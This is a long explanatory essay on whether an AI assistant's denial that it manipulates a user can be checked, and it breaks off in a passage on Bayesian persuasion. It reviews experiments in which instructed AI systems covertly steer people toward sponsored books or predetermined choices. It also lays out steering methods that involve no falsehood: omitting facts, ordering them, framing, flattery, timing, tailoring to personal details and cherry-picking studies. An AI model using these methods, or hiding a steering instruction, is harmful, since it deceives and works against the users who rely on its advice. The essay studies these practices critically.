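# Can a Highly Persuasive AI System's Claim Not to Manipulate Its User Be Verified?

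## What does a system deny when it says it is not manipulating you?

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from human writing. People ask such assistants for advice on money, health, politics and work, and the advice can change what they think. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden, intended or harmful. An assistant that is much better at arguing than its user could manipulate her and, if she asked, deny it. The denial could be false even if it were sincere, just as a person can manipulate a friend without realizing it.

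Suppose a user describes her present job and an offer in another city to an assistant, and asks whether to accept the offer. The assistant gives a friendly, well-organised answer that on balance favours the move. She asks whether the assistant is steering her, and it replies that it is not manipulating her and only wants to help her reach her own decision. The assistant could be denying several quite different things, and she needs to know which before she can check its reply.

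### Who might want her to take the job

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text, using novels, web pages and other writing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this material contains examples of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out easily, and that a model can learn to imitate them. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers, a reward function learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers that would earn a high reward. Because the reward is based on approval, which is only a proxy for quality, training rewards a confident tone if it wins over the judges even when the content is wrong. Carroll and colleagues think that a system trained this way, without other constraints, likely has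 an incentive to win approval by any means that work. This incentive can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

Someone may still want the system to steer the user. The deployer, the company or person who offers the assistant to the public, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually cannot see. Many of these instructions are routine, such as to be polite or stay on topic. But a deployer that runs a recruitment site and earns a fee for each accepted offer would benefit from instructing the model to show enthusiasm about partner employers, and the hiring company might pay for that instruction. Commercial steering of this kind is older than chatbots. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at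 moments when they felt "worthless", and that Uber had explored ways to influence its own drivers.

### Accounts of manipulation

The best-known account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Framing fits this definition well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because some evidence suggests that patients then agree to the operation more often. An assistant would be doing much the same if it told the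 user how many people are glad they moved for work but never how many regret it.

Guilt trips don't fit well with the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. He does this openly. Klenk's online marketer also knows exactly why she sees adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty, and they work on her anyway. His deeper objection is that, if manipulation must stay hidden, whether a car salesman's flattery is manipulative depends on whether the buyer sees through it, rather than on the salesman's conduct. The view is also awkward for the user with the job offer, who learns rather little from looking for manipulation and finding none, because any influence she could easily have spotted would not count.

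Robert Noggle looks instead at the state the influence leaves its target in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. An assistant could do it by repeatedly bringing up one bad week in the user's present job. Nagging and peer pressure are harder to place, since the target may see everything accurately and simply give in. Noggle took up that problem in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and by 2025 he held that such pressure also works through a mistake, because the target acts against their own better judgement. Nagging may not always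 work that way.

Philosophers in this camp also disagree about what makes a mental state faulty. Some say that the influencer must regard the belief as false or the emotion as unfit, while others say that the belief must actually be false or the emotion actually unfit. The difference matters for an AI assistant that passes on an outdated picture of rents in the new city in good faith. On the first view it is not manipulating the user, but on the second its denial could be sincere and false.

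On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates when they aim for another person to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. The test is whether they would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Manipulation in this sense requires neither secrecy nor error. A meditation app manipulates its users if it sends reminders to raise engagement, whatever the reminders show them about the worth of meditating. An assistant might also manipulate if its warm tone survived training only because warm answers scored well. The definition makes a great deal of ordinary selling manipulative. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because readers had imagined someone lazy and he meant to include careful schemers.

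Carroll and colleagues wrote with machines in mind and, instead of one definition, offer features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people would raise the reward that the system receives in training. In a causal diagram of the training setup, this means that a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person. If a developer trains on users' ratings, one such path goes from the answer, through the user's growing confidence in the move, to her rating.
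- **Intent.** An observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The definition makes no claim about consciousness.
- **Covertness.** The person is, to some degree, unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one proposal, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

A video recommender that gets someone to start a long series, and keeps them watching because they have already spent hours on it, could have all of these. A mathematics tutor is a harder case, because its training may well give it an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it plans accordingly, yet that is what the pupils came for. An incentive can also exist without the system ever acting on it. And identifying harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad, and people will disagree about that.

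### Can anyone define it well enough to build with?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, suspects that the search for a crisp definition will fail. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he points out that people's goals are neither fixed nor fully formed. A true fact about the new city can change what the user wants, and so can flattery. He finds no principled line between good and bad changes. He thinks people feel there is one because they picture a free will that nothing causes. On this picture, an act is a person's own if its causes trace back to that person's will, and manipulated if they trace back to someone else's. But desires have causes of their own, and the picture becomes less useful to a system the better it can predict someone. The distinction also partly reflects approval, since people tend to call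 an influence "counsel" when they like it.

Byrnes then considers possible fixes. A designer could penalise the system whenever the person ends up wanting something different from what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing, but this seems to penalise giving information too (he later said he may have overstated this objection). The designer could instead make the system indifferent to what people conclude, but a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. His current guess is that no definition exists that would work as a goal to build into an AI system.

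People who are good at changing what others want mostly call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes fears that a capable AI system could likewise steer people gradually while regarding its own conduct as helpful advice, in which case its denial of manipulation would be sincere.

He confines the argument to hypothetical systems modelled on the human brain and says "No comment on LLMs". Readers replied that some cases are clear and that people can judge many of the others. One suggested telling the system to avoid whatever the user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases to her. Another answered that a system with some further goal would search for influences that her standards fail to rule out. That seems right for a very capable system with such a goal, and it counts against using her standards as the only safeguard.

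Partial tests can still be useful. Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes identifying the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against some forms of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly calls secrecy a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires. Byrnes gives a strong reason not to rely on the word "manipulation" to restrain a powerful machine, but the user with the job offer would be content just to learn whether a recruiter had paid for the advice.

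### Four claims in one sentence

When an assistant says "I am not manipulating you", the claim could be about what it is trying to do, how it is doing it, how it changes the user, or whether someone set it up to manipulate them. The user does best to consider these claims separately.

| Reading | What the assistant would be claiming | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | It is not trying to bring about one choice over the other | Whether its advice shifts when only its stake in her choice changes; study of the model's internal workings |
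| Method | It uses no means that it would not openly describe to her | The conversation, together with what the assistant left out and why |
| Effect | Her view is what it would have been without the conversation | Comparison with people who did not have the conversation |
| Origin | Nobody instructed or trained it to steer her | The system prompt, the training data and the rewards used in training |

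The user can see some of the evidence about the system's methods but almost none of the other evidence, and her own impressions are a poor substitute for what she can't see. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

Effect requires a different sort of evidence, because people change their minds without any help and nobody can watch the same user decide twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to have a conversation or not, so that any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the conversation. If 50% of one group would take the job and 56% of the other, the gap is six percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers often report the gap in standard deviations; one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance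 between a single answer and the group's average. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday advice conversations. Such results describe groups, so they can't establish what a particular user would have thought without the conversation.

Some of the four claims can be false while others are true. If the assistant sets out the salary, the rents and the distance from her parents fairly, and she changes her mind, the effect claim is false. But nobody has wronged her, because she asked in order to have her thinking changed if it needed changing. The assistant might also conclude that the move would suit her, tell her so and argue for it openly. It would then have an aim concerning her choice, but its method would be legitimate. If it instead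 played down the distance to get around what it took to be an irrational fear of moving, it would also have a method to hide, even if it meant well.

Training can bias a system's answer even when the system has no aim to influence the user, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should change jobs. If the people who judged answers during training preferred encouraging ones, the assistant may now encourage nearly everyone who asks this. It could truthfully say that it has no plan for this user, even though its training makes it more likely to say yes. Or nothing in the training or the system prompt may favour the move, but the model infers halfway through the conversation that she is hoping for a yes and writes its answer to please her.

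The recruitment site's instruction makes the origin claim false before she types anything, and the claim stays false even if she has already decided to decline and the answer doesn't influence her. The assistant could follow that instruction while making only true statements, so she could check every fact in the conversation, find them all correct, and still not know about the instruction.

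## How strong is hidden influence by AI systems, and do people notice it?

The recruitment site's instruction matters much only if assistants are persuasive and users usually can't tell when one is pushing them. Researchers have tested both conditions. The most useful experiments compare an ordinary system with one given a hidden instruction that the researchers wrote, so they know that a denial of it would be false. Asking participants afterwards whether they noticed any steering shows how well people can judge a system's aim and method from the conversation alone.

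### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of raw persuasive ability, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group who had only chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

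The human side included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average they moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. In the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

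Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second round with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI system would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not reliably improve and they still trailed the AI systems by 4.1 points. Limiting the AI systems' length and speed made far more difference. Without limits, they wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

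So the advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. But the slowdown changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether people were convinced by the arguments, had too little time to think of objections, or took the number of points as a sign of a strong case.

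AI systems could be more persuasive than the tie suggests. Each message from these models was already about as persuasive as one from a coached debating champion, and a company has no obvious reason to slow its assistant to human typing speed. A stronger system might also persuade better in other ways, such as by picking the few claims most likely to sway a particular user. The experiments don't test that, because the researchers told every model in the policy studies to persuade by providing information.

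Persuading someone with facts is fair if the facts are accurate, but participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A user's impression that an assistant was honest is therefore little evidence of how it persuaded her.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had already reported sizeable effects on political behaviour and, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. People who check only whether their opinions have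 changed could therefore miss a change in their behaviour.

Most of the shift in attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had reported that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. This fading is somewhat reassuring in politics, but less so when someone has to decide before the effect fades, as with a job offer that expires in a few days.

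### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

A partner who argues for one side of a policy for 14 minutes makes its aim fairly obvious. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a setup much closer to the recruitment site's. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page. Others described what they liked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, and it recommended titles. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and a shopper choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

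The groups differed in how hard the system promoted those books:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for identifying sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
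| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no reliable difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. Even when the chatbot also hid its intent, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book was 13.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. A fifth group saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning, which did not reliably weaken the persuasion, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent can weaken it.

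Afterwards, the researchers asked all participants whether they had perceived bias or promotional steering. In the hidden condition, 14.6% said yes, compared with 22.3% when the model persuaded without trying to hide it. Ordinary users may notice less, because these participants had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and a direct question about bias probably prompts some people to say yes.

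The 9.5% in the table is the average score for identifying sponsored books. Participants who reported bias had to name the books the system had favoured, and their score was the percentage of those books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, so the average depends on both how many people reported bias and how accurately they named the books. In the hidden condition, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives about 9.9%, close to the published 9.5%.

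The same calculation, done in reverse, estimates how many people in the other groups reported bias. Search users who reported bias were right about only 24.4% of the books they named, little better than chance. Dividing the 2.9% average by 24.4% implies that roughly 12% of search users reported bias. The figure for the neutral chatbot is about 10%. Covert persuasion therefore raised the share of sponsored choices by 14 points over the neutral chatbot, while raising the share of users who reported bias by about five points. Few people suspected the covert chatbot, but those who did mostly named the right books.

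Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen by letting each participant keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points.

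Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had produced genuine conviction, which seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and in every condition most people gave theirs up for a dollar, so few of them can have cared much either way. The five-point drop is also larger than it looks, because it means that between an eighth and a sixth of those who had kept their book changed their minds. Still, most of them stood by their choice after learning how the system had promoted some of the books. So if the user takes the job and is happy with it, she cannot tell from that whether the assistant steered her.

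*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports an experiment on financial and emotional decisions with 233 participants. Some talked to a neutral assistant and others to one with a hidden incentive to promote a worse option. The groups rated the options similarly beforehand. Afterwards, people who had talked to a manipulative assistant rated the promoted option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower. The neutral assistant tended to help people recognise the best option, so part of the difference came from its help rather than from manipulation in the other groups.

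In 2024 Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and tended to prefer the answers that contained them. Writing assistants can also influence people. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant whose suggestions for the next few words leaned in favour for some writers and against for others. The posts leaned the same way, as did the writers' answers to a later survey, yet most writers didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other issues, including the death penalty.

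These experiments hid different things from people. The bookshop experiment hid an instruction. In a field experiment on Reddit, which its organisers abandoned, AI accounts debated users who did not know they were talking to machines. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the tactics those accounts used. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to signals from the user's body, and people rated it as more persuasive. An assistant could truthfully deny hiding one of these things while hiding another.

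### Eight weeks of quiet argument

One large field experiment, by contrast, found little effect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

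Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Kalla has also produced evidence that AI systems persuade well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Kalla now thinks survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to a persuasive conversation, which a chatbot in ordinary use cannot do.

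Both figures concern the same attitudes, so the topic can't explain the tenfold gap between them. The topic may help explain why covert influence looks so much weaker in Kalla's study than in the bookshop. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot argued against it, whereas few shoppers have a settled view of an unfamiliar novel.

Low exposure is a more promising explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an old distinction from public opinion research: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Someone who spends eight weeks asking a chatbot for recipes and help with emails may never mention economic policy. If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation on anyone who received it, but only about 9% of the group received one, the average effect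 would fall to 0.034.

Political campaigns already face the problem of hidden AI influence. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at an American firm that runs AI canvassing says the firm has sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 85 texts.

Concealment probably weakened the argument as well. The bookshop experiment gives a rough estimate of how much, because every shopper in the chat conditions asked for recommendations and got them. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion without concealment added 34.4 points to the share choosing a sponsored book, and hidden persuasion added 13.8, or 40% as much. Kalla's covert chatbot had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation. If concealment weakens persuasion by about the same proportion in politics as in bookselling, which is a large assumption, it explains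 part of Kalla's gap and leaves a factor of about four for dose and everything else.

Timing could explain part of that remainder. If Kalla measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, the open argument was still fresh, while a covert argument from the second week had had more than a month to fade. People also pay attention differently to a whole conversation about one policy than to a remark about it in an answer on something else. Testing an openly persuasive chatbot that waits for the subject to arise, or a covert one that raises it, would help separate these explanations.

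The result is good evidence against the fear that a general assistant could slowly shift its users' politics by slipping in arguments when the chance arises. It is much weaker evidence about advice, because the user with the job offer raises the subject herself, in detail, and wants an answer. The first reply therefore exposes her to the assistant's full influence.

### Why people miss it

An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that people can notice an AI assistant favouring one option without knowing how much it has influenced their decisions. According to a Russian-language news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the company asked 50 professional analysts to work with an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as which measure of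 productivity to use, and each choice had two defensible options.

The analysts were not told that a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue persuasively, never distort the data, and give up its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who already held a view switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed that view, and in 6% when the agent agreed with it.

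These analysts knew that the agent was advising them and could read all of its advice, but they misjudged its effect. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role. Although 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes word for word, only 15% openly acknowledged doing so.

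Anthropic deliberately made the agents' preferences strong, and the group of 50 people was small. Influence was also weaker when the analysts had calculated results and a threshold to compare them with. They had both by the time they decided whether to expand the programme, and 54% backed expansion when the agent recommended it, compared with 36% when it advised against it. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the hope that expertise will protect people from this kind of influence. The agents used mostly fair methods to promote preferences that did not have a fair origin, so an agent that said "I'm only giving you my honest analysis" would have been leaving out the coin toss behind its preference.

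People can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

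Decades later, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out a weakness in the study. Perhaps the shoppers looked from left to right and stuck with the latest pair unless an earlier one had seemed better. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order in which they looked, and they would not have been wrong to say that they didn't care about it. The researchers may have asked about the wrong cause. A user who wonders whether an assistant swayed her faces the same difficulty, because she has to guess the right feature of the conversation before she can ask herself about it.

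Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by changing the choice itself. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained their preference by citing features of the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness and later found it with jam, tea and answers to political questionnaires.

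Detection rates vary between these studies, partly because researchers have to decide whether a vague remark like "that one looked different" counts as noticing. Choosing a face or a jam is also a low-stakes task, so we can't infer that a person could fail to notice she had accepted the wrong job. But the ease with which people produce reasons does carry over to such decisions. A user may say she took a job for the salary, and fully believe it, whether or not she focused on salary because the assistant kept mentioning it.

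People's reports still have some value. In the bookshop, when the model made no effort to hide its persuasion, four out of five of the books that suspicious users named were sponsored. Users did well when the persuasion left visible signs in the text and somebody asked them to look for it.

### What hiding costs the persuader

The hidden condition in Salvi and colleagues' study was weaker, apparently because the model did less of what seemed to work. When it was free to push sponsored books, it tied them to the shopper's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books, and its descriptions of them were 67 words longer. When it was told to be subtle, those differences fell to 33 points and 29 words. Such differences statistically account for over 90% of the gap between the two conditions. That doesn't prove they caused the gap, because the researchers didn't vary these features one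 by one and the two groups took part about two weeks apart.

When the model was instructed to be subtle, the share of people reporting bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. About 10% reported bias even with the neutral chatbot. Reports above that baseline fell by about 60%, and so did the extra sponsored sales. On these figures, the instruction reduced persuasion and suspicion by about the same proportion.

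These results cover only five models following one instruction in sessions of about 11 minutes. A company with millions of conversations could measure which wordings sell without arousing suspicion and train its system to use them. It may not need to, because more than three-quarters of shoppers noticed nothing even when the model didn't try to hide its influence. A seller who doesn't fear the suspicious minority would do better to let the model push products without concealment.

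Secrecy can also help the persuader. In *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' bodies lost some of its advantage once the researchers told users about the sensing. A system has to use less of a technique to hide it, but it can hide what it knows about a user without holding back, and this may keep her from discounting what it tells her. However, the study covered only 96 conversations, and the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so familiarity or fatigue could have caused some of the change.

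Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that leading models beat the best human persuaders in studies, but argues that this has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that every political campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology, so its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is more cautious and says that having this ability may be easier than turning it into meaningful real-world influence.

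Kalla's paper appeared eight days after Tadepalli's essay and supports him on covert political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of open persuasion, since few people outside a paid study will sit through 14 minutes of argument with a stranger. Tadepalli's inference from silence is weaker, because an effect of one percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result, and people who have been successfully influenced in secret believe they made up their own minds. The bookshop researchers could detect the influence only because they had chosen the sponsored books and had a comparison group.

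His argument is also about politics, where the persuader has to find an audience, whereas people seek out commercial advice themselves. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of American consumers made a purchase with the help of AI in December 2025, and those people came to the assistant with a decision to make and asked it what to do. Someone who asks about a job offer is in much the same position. She may have more at stake than the shoppers and think harder about it, which should protect her to some extent, but Kalla's 0.034 is a poor guide to how far a paid-for answer could move her.

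## How can a system steer someone without saying anything false?

The recruitment site's assistant could steer the user without lying to her, and lying might not help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that a large model told to use fabricated information persuaded people no better than it did with the standard instruction to use information. The estimated effect was 0.7 percentage points lower, a gap that chance could explain. Lies are also risky because she can look up the rents or ask the new employer about the salary, so a site that earns a fee when she accepts has good reason to keep every sentence true.

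In the late 1980s, the communication researcher Steven McCornack found that people do much the same. He described situations that tempt people to lie and asked students what they would say. Most of their answers mixed truth and falsehood, which he explained in 1992 with information manipulation theory. The theory builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners assume a speaker is telling them enough, saying what is true, keeping to the point and being clear. A speaker can mislead by quietly breaking any of these expectations while the listener still relies on it, and only breaking the expectation of truth requires a falsehood. If the assistant doesn't mention that people keep leaving the team she would join, she will assume the team has no such problem.

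### Six facts about a job

Suppose the assistant knows six facts about the offer. The salary is 15% higher, the manager is well liked and the firm pays for training. But rents in the new city are a third higher, three of the team's eight members left last year, and the firm can dismiss her at a week's notice during her first six months.

The assistant can choose which facts to give. If it leaves out the three departures, the team looks stable. It can also choose which options to mention. She asked whether to accept the job, but she could also ask her current employer for a raise or wait for a job closer to her parents. An answer that only compares accepting with declining hides those options, neither of which earns the site any money.

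Even if the assistant gives all six facts, it can order them so that she reads about the salary and the manager first and has a good impression by the time she gets to the rents. It can emphasise one side by spending four sentences on the training and half a sentence on the notice period. And it can frame the departures by saying that five of the eight people stayed.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models steer people without saying anything false when given a reason to. The study used 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against, and had 12 models summarise the same facts under two system prompts. One prompt called for a concise summary to support the person's decision. The other gave the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but no instructions on how to pursue it.

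The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included, and they kept more than 98% of the facts on both sides with or without it. But when the researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the goal led models to put the favourable fact first in roughly 11 more pairs out of every 100. The wording also moved towards the institution's goal by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one fact in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". All 12 models shifted their framing, and seven changed how much space they gave each side. Workplace scenarios were among the worst affected, while most models showed almost no distortion in legal ones.

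A user who checks that an answer contains every important fact would miss most of what Giannouris and colleagues found. Their results probably understate how much assistants select facts in ordinary use. A model summarising six short facts has little reason to drop one, whereas an assistant answering an open question about a job offer chooses from everything it has learned about cities, employers and careers. The scores also describe only the text, so they don't show how many people would have decided differently.

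Other means, such as timing, depend on the conversation more than on the facts. The assistant can bring up the deadline just after the user has complained about her boss, or finish by offering to draft her acceptance letter. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists carefully timed personal questions among the patterns that build trust and are hard to notice. It also cites reports that conversational search services are trying out "sponsored follow-up questions", which turn a suggestion about what to ask next into an advert.

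Warmth is harder to object to because people like it. The assistant might tell the user that it takes courage to consider leaving a safe job. In interviews with 34 people, Shi and colleagues found that participants readily spotted faked authority or a commercial agenda but often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had advisers argue for predetermined answers to reasoning questions, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the success, since advisers may also flatter people who are already starting to agree.

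Warmth can affect the content of advice too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers. The increase was 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. If the user with the job offer says she is sure the rents will come down, a warmer assistant is more likely to agree with her.

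The assistant can also tailor its answer to what she has revealed, as the bookshop chatbots did when they tied sponsored titles to shoppers' tastes. Suppose she mentioned that her father never left his home town and regretted it. The assistant could then truthfully say that many people regret the chances they didn't take. The method claim, that the assistant uses only methods it would openly describe to her, is most useful in cases like this. An honest adviser could say, "I mentioned regret because you told me about your father," but she might be less receptive to the advice after hearing that.

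### Five studies out of ten

Selecting which true evidence to show can move a careful reader a long way. Suppose there are ten equally good and independent studies of whether people who move for work are glad they did, five on each side. Each study should either double or halve a reader's odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. After reading all ten studies she is back at 50%, because the five doublings and five halvings cancel out.

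The assistant shows her four favourable studies and one unfavourable study. If she takes them as representative of the research, she doubles her odds four times and halves them once, which brings them to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Everything she has read is accurate, and the one unfavourable study makes the selection look fair.

Smaller omissions also matter. If the assistant left out one unfavourable study and showed her the other nine, she would end at 67%. If it left out two unfavourable studies, she would end at 80%.

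Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about how the five studies reached her. If she knew that the assistant had looked for four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, she would realise that it could have found them in almost any body of research. She would then learn little from them except that at least four favourable studies exist.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Knowing how someone selected the evidence doesn't fully protect a person either. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who reasons perfectly and a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence she would acquit everyone.

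The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. He can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so when the result points to guilt, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

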